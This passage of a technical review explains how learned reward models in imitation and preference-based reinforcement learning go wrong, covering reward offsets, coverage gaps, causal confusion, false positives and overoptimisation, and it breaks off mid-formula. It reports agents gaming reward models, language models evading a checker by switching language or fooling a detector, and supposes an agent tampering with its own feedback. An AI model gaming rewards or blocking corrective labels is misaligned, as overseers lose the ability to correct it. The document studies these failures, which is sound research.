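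Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derive a more general condition. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and earn R, or it can alternate between a wrong action and a right one indefinitely. Summing the rewards as for the discounted loops above, alternating is worth γR/(1 − γ²). This is more than R whenever the discount factor γ exceeds 0.618, and at γ = 0.99 it is almost 50 times R.

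A biased formula can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues tested the always-positive reward on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. They used an untrained discriminator that output D = 0.5 for everything, so the agent received 0.69 for each step before it fell. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly.

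The same always-positive reward failed when the task was to finish quickly. In one task, a simulated Kuka robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, and in another it had to push one block next to another. People recorded 600 demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and controller. Even with all 600, an agent trained on this reward completely failed to imitate them.

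### Learning what the end is worth

The repair that Kostrikov and colleagues propose is to learn a reward for what comes after the episode. Their algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, adds an artificial *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. An extra input tells the discriminator that this state has been reached, and all the other inputs are set to zero. The discriminator sees the state in both the expert's data and the agent's, and gives it a reward rₐ like any other. An ending is then worth the reward of the last step plus

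γrₐ / (1 − γ)

If D is 0.5 in the absorbing state and the reward is −log(1 − D), this sum is about 69 at a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that stayed in the episode forever and earned 0.69 per step would get about the same, so it would gain nothing by lasting longer. If the expert usually reaches the goal and the agent doesn't, the absorbing state is more common in the expert's data, D rises there, and ending becomes more attractive than staying. If the expert keeps its balance while the agent falls over, the opposite happens.

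Discriminator-Actor-Critic quickly learned both tasks with the robot arm. However, the published algorithm also uses log D − log(1 − D) as its reward, so the comparison may not show how much of the improvement came from the absorbing state.

A similar repair works for comparisons. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, add steps in an absorbing state to the preference data and fix their reward at zero. Suppose one clip contains ten ordinary steps, while another contains three ordinary steps and then seven in the absorbing state. An offset of c now adds 10c to the first clip's total reward and 3c to the second's, so the predicted preference depends on c. If people prefer the clip that finishes, training pushes the offset down. This assumes that the data include clips with endings and that annotators judge sensibly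 between an agent that has finished and one that is still going. In 2022, Knox and colleagues found that without a stopgap for the offset, the standard method performed "catastrophically poorly" on grids with episodes of varying length, with both simulated and human preferences.

They also argue that people's judgements may contain a natural zero. In the grid where each step costs 1 point, two clips of two steps each earn −2, even if one heads for the goal and the other heads away from it. The standard formula predicts that people will choose either clip with equal probability, but most people would probably prefer the first. Knox and colleagues propose instead that people judge a clip by its *regret*, or how much its actions reduce the best return the agent could still get. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so this model predicts that people will prefer the first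 with probability 0.98.

If this is right, a network trained on such judgements learns a score of zero for the best action in each state and a negative score for every other action. The agent then can't earn more than zero around any loop, and it behaves optimally if it always takes the highest-scoring action. A fitted network won't reproduce these scores exactly, and Knox and colleagues find that when its best score in some state differs from zero, the consequences depend on the highest total reward the agent can collect around any loop. The regret formula also assumes that annotators can recognise the best actions, which is less likely in unfamiliar tasks.

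### Neutral rewards

Jena and colleagues propose a simpler repair that uses log D − log(1 − D) without a learned reward for the end of the episode. They call this reward *neutral* because it can be positive or negative. Suppose an ideal discriminator gives R for an expert action and −R for any other. One step from the goal, alternating between a wrong action and a right one is now worth −R/(1 + γ), or about −0.5R at a discount factor of 0.99, while finishing is still worth R.

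The two rewards have to balance closely for this to work. If the penalty for the wrong action were 5% smaller than the reward for the right one, alternating would be worth about twice as much as finishing. Continued training offers some protection, because looping steps become more common in the agent's data and the discriminator can lower their D. Their value can then fall below zero with a neutral reward, but not with −log(1 − D).

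Jena and colleagues tested the formulas in five small grid worlds, using 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each from a trained expert. In *Empty*, the agent only has to reach a goal, and in *DoorKey*, it first has to fetch a key and open a door. Episodes in these two tasks end early only on success. In the other three, they can also end early in failure. In *GoToDoor*, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In *RedBlueDoors*, the agent should open a red door before a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In *DistShift*, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava.

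| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Each figure is a success rate over 60 test runs, 20 for each of three random seeds. With the always-positive reward, the agent almost never succeeded, and its episodes kept running to the time limit. With D fixed at 0.5, the agent received the same penalty on every step and learned to end the episode quickly. It solved *Empty* this way without any demonstrations, but never succeeded in *RedBlueDoors*.

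In *GoToDoor*, Discriminator-Actor-Critic succeeded about as often as an agent choosing doors at random. Jena and colleagues explain that the algorithm uses the same absorbing state for every ending. If most of the return comes from that state, the agent's choice of door hardly affects its return. However, they tested their own version of the algorithm, which learns only from fresh experience, while the original also reuses stored experience.

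The evidence that neutral rewards are better than log D is weaker. In the three tasks that could end in failure, agents trained with the neutral reward succeeded in only two to seven more runs out of 60 than agents trained with log D, and each method had only three trained agents.

Neutral rewards also do badly in some tasks where the agent has to stay upright. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. On a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance, the neutral reward scored about 0 on Hopper, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2d, while the always-positive reward scored between 1.0 and 1.1 on all three. Kostrikov and colleagues had already described a likely reason. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so D is low and most neutral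 rewards are negative. The agent then learns to end episodes early, before it has learned to imitate the expert.

In HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot runs for a fixed number of steps, all eight formulas scored within about two percentage points of one another. One would expect this if the formulas' main problem is how they interact with the end of the episode.

Wang's results also suggest that a positive reward can be too large, even when staying upright is part of the task. Using D itself as the reward gave a score of 1.11 on Ant, but using e raised to the power D gave −0.01. The second formula gives between 1 and 2.72 points at every step, so the agent receives a lot of reward however badly it moves. Wang suspects that this disrupts learning early in training.

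### Fixed-length episodes

If every episode lasts 200 steps, the offset adds 200c whether the agent finishes, loiters or fails, so finishing stays 2 points ahead whatever the offset is. Christiano and colleagues also avoided episodes of varying length. Their simulated robots no longer ended an episode by falling over. They received a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, and the reward model had to learn this penalty from comparisons. In the Atari games, the program still restarted the game after it ended but did not send the agent an end-of-episode signal.

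Their main reason was that an ending can reveal what the task is. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, gives two standard tests as examples. Longer episodes are better in *CartPole*, where the agent has to keep a pole upright, and shorter ones are better in *MountainCar*, where it has to drive up a hill. An agent can solve either task with a reward model that has learned only whether the reward should be positive or negative. By default, the library therefore stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL or a comparison-based reward model on episodes of varying length. Users can override this, for example when a robot's fall ends the episode but the task is to solve a Rubik's cube.

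The documentation also warns that learning a reward for the absorbing state doesn't remove this hint. It only lets all algorithms use the hint equally well. The hint is a problem for researchers who want to measure how much a reward model has learned from people, but a designer who only wants a working robot may welcome the extra information.

Fixed-length episodes cancel an error only if it is the same on every step. Suppose the network scores waiting at the goal 0.02 lower than waiting elsewhere. An agent that finishes after 20 steps loses 3.6 points over the remaining 180, which is more than the 2 points it earned. It would do better to finish at the last moment, or never to finish if it can't tell how much time is left.

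Hiding the end of a game can also create problems. Ibarz and colleagues also ran their Atari games as one continuous episode. When a program based on the game score gave the feedback, they added a penalty at the end of each game. In *Seaquest*, a submarine has to surface for air, but the agent never learned to do so. The penalty was small, and the agent could make up for it by using the extra time to shoot enemies. Comparisons also failed to convey how many more points the game gives for rescuing divers than for shooting. The agent scored about 500 points. An agent trained on the game score itself scored 12,400, but it received far more reward information. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, human annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball because the restart gave it an easy hit.

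### Normalisation and the choice of sign

Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned reward by shifting and rescaling it. Ibarz and colleagues did this every 100,000 steps, giving the reward a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the clips labelled so far. They also added a term to the loss that discouraged large positive or negative rewards. This sets the offset by convention rather than from evidence about the task. When an episode can end early, setting the mean to zero amounts to assuming that an average step is worth exactly as much as having finished.

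In the grid where the agent loses 1 point per step, the mean reward is −1, so normalisation subtracts −1 and leaves every step with a reward of zero. The agent then has no reason to prefer the goal to wandering, and even a small positive error in the learned reward around a loop could keep it there. Normalisation is safer with fixed-length episodes, where the offset doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Christiano and colleagues used the two together, as did Ibarz and colleagues. Normalisation also keeps the scale of the reward steady, which Ibarz and colleagues found important for stable training.

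Some recent projects choose the sign of the offset to suit the task. *HuMBLE* (2026), in which humanoid robots learn to walk from human motion, adds a constant positive reward at every step to discourage early endings and keep the total offset positive. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes the opposite choice for robots that handle objects, where success ends the episode. The method bounds the learned reward and subtracts its maximum, making the reward negative at every step to encourage the robot to finish.

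*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) presents a reward formula, found by automated search, with values between 0 and 1. It rewards near-random behaviour less than GAIL's usual formula does, which may make learning more stable. But because the reward is never negative, Jena and colleagues' argument about alternating between wrong and right actions still applies if the task ends at a goal.

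Choosing the sign by hand works if the designer knows whether episodes should be long or short. It is less reliable when an episode can end in either success or failure, as in *GoToDoor*, because a negative reward on every step also encourages the agent to open the nearest door, even if it is the wrong one.

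## How gaps enter through feedback and model fitting

Most errors in a learned reward are confined to particular states, unlike a constant offset, which affects every step equally. These errors can arise when a program selects clips for comparison, when people judge the clips, or when a network generalises from their judgements.

### Where the comparison data run out

A reward network learns only from the states in its comparison data, so its outputs for other states are extrapolated and may be wrong. Designers usually test the network on comparisons they held back from training, but these come from the same states and rarely reveal those errors.

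Suppose 0.1% of the comparisons involve a gap and the network gets all of them wrong. A test set of 1,000 pairs then contains one such pair on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If the network is right 95% of the time elsewhere, the gap lowers its accuracy to 94.9%. Nobody would notice that drop, because accuracy typically varies by about 0.7 points between test sets by chance.

States in the gap are far more common in the trained agent's episodes than in the data. If the agent takes 20 steps to reach them and stays until the end of a 1,000-step episode, it spends 98% of its time in states that made up 0.1% of the data. Test accuracy weights each state by how often it occurs in the data, but the agent's return depends on the states it visits, and it goes to those with the highest scores.

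The few labels from inside the gap may not be enough to correct it, partly because Ibarz and colleagues assume that annotators answer at random one time in ten. Under this assumption, the more confident the network is in its mistake, the less a correct label does to change it. If the network gives a probability of only 0.001 to the clip that the annotator chose, the answer is treated as probably random, and it affects the two clips' rewards less than 2% as much as it would without the assumption.

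Coverage also depends on how well the agent already plays. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where points are rare, most pairs of clips contain no points, so the comparison is a tie. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents made no progress in these games from comparisons alone. Agents did better when they first learned from recordings of an expert, which took them to states where comparisons were informative.

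In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated tasks to study what happens when a network passes its tests but has poor coverage. In *Reacher*, a two-jointed arm brings its fingertip to a target. In *Feeding*, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in *Itch Scratching*, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert on a known true reward and recorded it with different amounts of random action mixed in. A program compared every pair among 324 recordings, producing 52,326 error-free labels. They fitted a reward network to these labels and trained a new agent on its output for a million steps.

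| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy on test pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, agent trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate, agent trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned return of the first agent | 45.0 | 277 | 16.6 |
| Learned return of the second agent | 3.4 | 124 | 10.3 |

In all three tasks, the network gave a higher return to the agent that did the task badly, so the fault was in the learned reward.

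The failure in *Feeding* came from poor coverage. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, so they seldom show it behind the person's head. As a simplified example, let x be the spoon's position on a line through the mouth, with the mouth at 0 and the space in front of the face below 0. A reward for closeness would be −|x|, but the network learned something more like x. These are equal when the spoon is in front of the face. At 0.2 behind the mouth, the correct reward is −0.2 but the network gives +0.2, so the robot gets more reward for moving the spoon past the person's head than for feeding them.

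More data of the same kind raised the success rate in *Feeding* from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326, but in *Itch Scratching* the rate never rose above about 1%. A larger network did not reliably help either. Tien and colleagues measured how far the rewards learned by two networks were from the true reward, using a distance that is zero when two reward functions are equivalent. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the comparison data (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states that agents visited during training (0.707 against 0.598).

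### Labels that reward apparent progress

Most of the labels in the Atari experiments came from a program that compared clips by game score. Ibarz and colleagues repeated some of the runs with human annotators, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. The human labels gave better results only in *Beamrider*. Results were clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*, and about as good in most other games. Each game had only one run with human labels, so small differences mean little.

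Careless mistakes explain part of the deficit. The annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the program's labels at similar rates, performance fell in *Montezuma's Revenge* but hardly changed in most other games. The robot tasks were more sensitive to label errors. Tien and colleagues simulated annotators who choose at random with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, which made just under 3% of the labels wrong. The reward networks still scored well on test pairs, but the agents trained with those networks did much worse.

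The rest of the deficit came from how the annotators judged clips. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in a clip, but they also rewarded behaviour that looked promising, so their preference for exploration in a particular direction led to reward pits. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, their dislike of clips in which the character died produced a passive agent. This is another kind of pit, because an agent that does very little can avoid death for the whole episode. Shaping the reward this way isn't always harmful, and Ibarz and colleagues think it probably explains the better result in *Beamrider*.

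Rewarding apparent progress is a sensible way to teach a person or a dog, since the teacher can stop praising a partial success once the learner has mastered it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people teach software this way. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, marked with punishments and rewards. In the first two episodes, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, others an alright dog that took a safe detour, and others a good dog that took the best route. In the third episode, every dog took the safe detour.

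People who had seen a bad dog gave the first step of that detour an average of +9.8, while those who had seen an alright dog gave it −18.3 and those who had seen a good one gave it −10.8. People praised the same step when it was an improvement on what they had seen and marked it down otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the agent usually does in that state. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The middle action has an advantage of +1 if the agent usually takes the worst action, and −1 if it usually takes the best. Praise for the best action also fades to zero as the agent comes to take that action habitually.

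*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes two other experiments in which people's feedback was more consistent with commenting on the learner's actions than with giving it a reward to maximise. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal found that untrained people also used rewards to guide a simulated robot's future actions, and that they gave more positive than negative feedback.

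A program that treats these comments as rewards can reward an agent for going in circles, even if every comment was accurate when the teacher made it. Suppose a robot has to go from room A through room B to finish a task. A clumsy robot can expect to earn 2 points from A and 8 from B, so the teacher gives +6 for moving to B. Later, a more skilled robot can expect 9 points from A and 10 from B, so the teacher gives −1 for moving back to A. A network that learns both numbers will give +5 for every round trip, although the trip achieves nothing. If the teacher had judged both moves by the clumsy robot's expected points, the rewards would have been +6 and −6, which cancel, as the bonuses do in potential-based shaping.

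New labels for the move to B would shrink this surplus, but only gradually if the old labels stay in the data. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label and trained on random samples from the full set.

MacGlashan and colleagues also demonstrated the opposite problem, in which praise weakened good behaviour. They trained a small wheeled robot with TAMER, an algorithm that treats each piece of feedback as an example of the correct reward. The trainer gave many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. But after the trainer rewarded this once, the robot drove forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier burst and so lowered its estimate of the reward for staying. They proposed another algorithm, COACH, which uses feedback directly to make recent actions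 more or less likely, so any reward for staying strengthens that behaviour.

The dog experiment used a slider, and its result may not fully apply to comparisons. When an annotator compares two clips from the same stage of training, both show roughly the same level of skill, so the annotator's changing standard matters less. But annotators still prefer clips that look like progress, and Ibarz and colleagues cite MacGlashan and colleagues when they discuss their own reward pits.

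Comparisons also leave out information that even a perfectly accurate annotator has. A choice between rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same label as a choice between 10 and 100, and the network can learn the difference only if other pairs connect the values in between. The label also doesn't identify which of a clip's 25 steps earned the preference, so the network may give the reward slightly too early. An agent could then collect the reward and turn back before completing the event. Ibarz and colleagues found that poorly timed rewards made the learned reward exploitable in some games, even where it matched the score well over longer stretches.

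### What the annotator or the network cannot see

The simulated hand that hovered between the camera and the object fooled annotators because a flat image contains little information about depth. Every point on a line from the camera to the object appears at the same place in the image, so the hand could be anywhere along that line and still seem to be touching the object. More labels would have repeated the same mistake and made the network more confident in it. The annotators needed more information about depth, which the added visual cues were meant to provide.

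Sometimes the reward network's inputs leave out something important that the annotator can see. Tien and colleagues tested this in *Feeding* by hiding the inputs that describe what happens to the food. In these runs, an agent trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network had those inputs and 4% of the time when it didn't. In the second case, the agent brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food either, so the missing information was essential for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

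### Features that accompany success

A network may also have all the relevant inputs and still rely on something that accompanies success without causing it. This is *causal confusion*, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" when it occurs in a reward model. The cleaning robot that might learn to carry dirt to the bin's usual cell had a correct reward. A confused reward model instead rewards the wrong goal, so an agent that pursues that goal perfectly will still fail.

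In *Reacher*, the agent folded its arm and spun at high speed. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network's inputs also included joint speed. Fast states had a slightly higher true reward in the recordings, so the network learned a small positive weight for speed. If this weight were 0.01 per unit of speed and the recorded speeds went up to 10, speed would add at most 0.1 to the learned reward in the recordings. An arm spinning at a speed of 500 would gain 5 points on every step. Spinning is also a reward pit, because the agent can continue until the episode ends.

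The same network correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but its training comparisons had never included a folded arm spinning that fast. The agent did far better when Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, and its performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Ibarz and colleagues similarly covered the score on the Atari screen with a black patch so that the network could not infer the reward from it.

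Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in *Feeding*, because the network had misused a relevant one, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. In *Itch Scratching*, the agent earns the reward only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact, and does not press too hard. The network instead gave extra weight to the movement of two joints, and the agent turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch. The agent still failed after Tien and colleagues supplied more data, larger networks, perfect labels and all the relevant inputs, and removed the irrelevant ones. It did much better once they added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched.

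The method worked better in *HalfCheetah*, a simulated running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network could observe. With 7,140 or more comparisons, the learned reward no longer gave a clearly worse agent the higher score. Causal confusion may be less of a problem when one observable quantity determines success. But test accuracy predicted the agents' performance poorly, and some networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

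### Inputs that fool the network

Neural networks that classify images have a related weakness. Anyone who knows a network's weights can calculate how each pixel affects an output, then change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. Each change is too small to notice, but together the changes can alter the result completely. Ibarz and colleagues' reward network takes as input four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so many tiny changes could add up.

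An agent playing Atari can't edit these numbers. It acts only through 18 joystick actions, so it can only produce images that the game can draw, and it receives the reward without seeing the network's weights. A misleading image matters only if some sequence of actions leads to it and the agent finds that sequence during training. The network may therefore make many errors that the agent can never use.

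The protection this gives depends on what the environment allows. *Reacher* allowed the arm to spin much faster than it did in the recordings, so the agent reached a serious error using ordinary movements. A program that writes text has even more freedom, because it chooses every word of the output that the reward model scores.

Designers can also make the reward network less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Ibarz and colleagues added random noise to these inputs so that the network would not fit its few thousand labels too closely. They also discovered by accident that the agent's own network was fragile. The black patch over the score was in a slightly different place in the expert's recordings than in the agent's games, which reduced the agent's score to zero in the games that relied most on the recordings. Attempts to make the agent's network more robust with noise lowered its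 performance.

### Why false high scores do more harm

Suppose an agent can take any of ten equally good routes to a goal, or enter a dead end. If the reward model scores one of the good routes too low, the agent takes another and loses nothing. If it scores the dead end higher than all the routes, the agent goes there every time. Because the agent seeks the highest score, a single overestimate can determine its behaviour, while an underestimate matters only if it affects an option the agent needs.

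A *false positive* is a reward for unwanted behaviour, and a *false negative* is a missing reward for wanted behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) compared the effects of these errors on a robot arm that had to reach a target. They randomly turned some negative rewards into positive ones, or the reverse. The arm learned the task even with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

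This comparison isn't quite even. If the arm is at the target on 1% of steps, a 10% false positive rate creates about ten false rewards for every true one, while a 10% false negative rate affects only one step in a thousand. Random false positives also differ from a gap because they raise the average reward equally everywhere away from the target. The target still earns the highest average reward, so most of the harm must come from the noise they add to learning.

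In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) put the errors in fixed places. In one version of their test, the reward model failed to reward some of the task's intermediate goals. In the other, it rewarded all of them but also gave a small bonus of 0.1 at certain wrong locations. The false bonuses did more damage, even though the agent could collect each one only once. Here too the comparison is uneven, because a given percentage of the map contains many more places than the same percentage of the goals.

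Huang and colleagues mainly studied vision-language models as reward functions. These models convert images or video and text into vectors (lists of numbers), and a common reward is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is high when they point in nearly the same direction. A designer can write an instruction such as "climb the ladder" and reward the agent when its behaviour seems to match. Huang and colleagues tested this in the survival game *Crafter*, *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a hard navigation task in the grid world Minigrid. They compared this reward with no extra reward and with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The scores below are for Pixl2R, a reward model that judges the current video frame.

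| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, corrected | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R, corrected, with novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The uncorrected reward was worse than no extra reward in every game, though only slightly in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In that game, agents received reward in large parts of the room, even for falling off cliffs. They also tended to repeat the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in one direction, much as the human annotators' labels had encouraged them to do.

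Huang and colleagues traced these false positives to differences that the similarity score does not capture. They played recordings backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two tasks and removed one of the tasks. The recordings no longer matched the instructions, but they still got high scores. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine could therefore earn reward for only picking up the tool.

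Their correction, BiMI, rewards the agent only when the similarity exceeds a high threshold, and only once per instruction. It also subtracts the fraction of steps on which the previous policy triggered the same signal. If an instruction seemed complete on 80% of those steps, its reward falls from 1 to 0.2. This tripled the score in Minigrid but lowered it in *Crafter*, where even combining it with the novelty bonus did worse than no extra reward. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, which have very rare rewards and long sequences of steps, may exaggerate the harm from false positives. In other tasks, rewarding a partly correct attempt might help the agent explore.

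More recent models still make this kind of error. *VLAW* (2026) uses a version of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to judge from 16 video frames whether a robot has succeeded. Even after fine-tuning, the model too often judged failed attempts successful when it answered yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false positives. The evaluation covered only 40 hand-labelled attempts, and a stricter threshold may also reject some real successes.

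Rejecting real successes does little harm if the agent can find another way to earn the reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained language models with a checker that rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. The models eventually found ways around the checker and improved. A Qwen model switched to Chinese, while an OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. If the checker had rejected every answer to a category of questions, the models could not have learned from those questions.

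A false low score can also be harder to discover than a false high score. Online feedback can correct a false high score because the agent keeps producing clips of the behavior that earns it. But the agent avoids states with a false low score, so annotators may never see the clips they would need to correct it.

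## What happens when an agent is trained against a fixed reward model

A fixed reward model gets no new labels while the agent trains on it, so any gap it has at the start is still there at the end. The agent can find a gap by accident during training or, if it can plan, by working out which outcomes the model scores highest.

### How trial and error finds a gap

An agent that learns by trial and error can't aim for a gap it has never visited, so it must first get there by chance. This is likely in reinforcement learning because the agent tries unusual actions in case one turns out well. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, the share of random actions fell from 10% to 1% over the first 100,000 steps. Even at 1%, a run of 50 million steps contains about half a million random actions.

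When one of these actions leads to a high score, training makes the agent more likely to repeat it. The Atari agents stored up to a million recent steps and learned from samples of them. The algorithm sampled a step more often if its outcome had differed from the agent's estimate, so a step with an unexpectedly high reward influenced training more than an ordinary one.

The agent then enters the gap more often, which gives it more chances to learn that the gap scores well. Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between doing the task, which the reward model scores at 1, and entering a gap, which it scores at 3. At first, it enters the gap in 0.1% of episodes. A simple policy-gradient algorithm, which shifts probability towards actions that score above average, learns slowly about an option that the agent rarely tries. About 88% of the training needed to raise the probability of entering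 the gap from 0.1% to 90% is spent getting from 0.1% to 1%, and less than 3% is spent getting from 10% to 90%. A designer who watched only the true score would see almost no change for most of the run, then a sudden collapse.

By then, the agent spends most of its time in states that were rare or absent in the comparison data. Random actions from these states can take it even further from the data, where the reward model may have larger errors.

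### Frozen reward models in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of freezing the reward model in nine games: *Beamrider*, *Breakout*, *Enduro*, *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pong*, *Private Eye*, *Q\*bert* and *Seaquest*. They first trained an agent and a reward model together, with online feedback. They then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, or about 39 days of play at 15 steps per second.

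The new agent did not score significantly better than the first agent in any of the nine games, even though learning from a finished reward model should have been easier than learning from one that kept changing, as the first agent had to. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where the learned reward rose sharply while the game score plummeted.

The method's agents could play all three games reasonably well when trained with online feedback. When also trained with expert recordings, they averaged about 35,000 points in *Hero*, 3,000 in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 52,000 in *Private Eye*. Ibarz and colleagues don't describe the exploits, but they connect them to the slightly mistimed rewards discussed earlier.

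A reward model that produced one good agent can still fail when used to train another, probably because the labels corrected only the errors that the first agent ran into. A new agent takes different random actions, so it can find errors that the first one missed. A successful training run is therefore weak evidence that its reward model is safe to reuse.

Some exploits still occurred with online feedback, but they were temporary. Game scores sometimes fell for a while as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. Their evidence for the collapses is limited because they show how training progressed in only one run for each of the three games. The other six games had no comparable collapse, so a frozen reward model does not always fail within 50 million steps.

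Online feedback also corrects only behaviour that annotators think is wrong. Their labels created the reward pits during online training, presumably because new labels kept reinforcing the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar failure a year earlier, when comparisons collected only at the start of training led to the endless *Pong* volleys. A program labelled the clips according to the game score, so human error was not the cause. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour changed during training and that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

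In *Pong*, a player scores when the opponent misses the ball. A beginner misses often and rarely scores, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and few won ones. A network fitted to those clips could learn to penalise a miss without learning to reward a winning shot. An agent that kept a volley going forever would then earn about as much reward as one that won.

### Agents that plan against the reward model

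An agent that finds a gap by accident usually has to visit it many times before its behaviour changes much, and each visit produces clips that an annotator could mark down. An agent that plans may not need these visits, because it can use a model of its environment to predict where a sequence of actions would lead and score the result with the reward model before acting. In an extreme case, an agent with access to the reward model's weights could calculate which states score highest and then look for actions that lead to them.

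The states a reward model scores highest may be nothing like what the designers wanted. A similar problem arises when researchers adjust an image to make a classifier as confident as possible that it shows a dog. The result looks more like a dog than random noise does, but it isn't a picture of a dog. How much harm an agent would do by searching for the highest-scoring states depends on how close those states are to good ones.

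Planning also makes online feedback less effective. Annotators can mark down a plan only after the agent has carried it out, which is too late if the plan does serious damage the first time. An agent that could predict how its training works might also foresee that new labels would lower its plan's score. Preventing those labels would be reward tampering, and it would earn the agent more reward under the current model.

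Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched directly for text that a reward model scores highly, without using an agent or an environment. They used Starling 7B-alpha, which scores chatbot answers. Their algorithm used the model's gradients, which indicate how changes to the input affect the score, to improve sequences of 133 tokens (words or parts of words) over 1,000 iterations. The best sequence scored 2.24, while the comparison chatbot averaged 0.33. Kwa and colleagues consider this a small gain, but they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so the result doesn't rule out much larger errors elsewhere.

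### A law for overoptimisation

In the Atari experiments, researchers could check the learned reward against the game score. A language model that answers questions has no such score, and collecting enough human judgements to track its progress is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people. They called it the *gold* model and treated its score as the true reward.

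The gold model had 6 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to prompts, marking the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model to maximise a proxy's score and tracked the gold score during training. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the proxy score continued to rise, a pattern called *overoptimisation*.

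They measured how far training had gone by the *KL divergence* between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(x) ln[π(x) / π₀(x)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs x. The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. If the trained policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave one time in 1,000, it is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward over the starting policy was close to

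R = d(a − b ln d)

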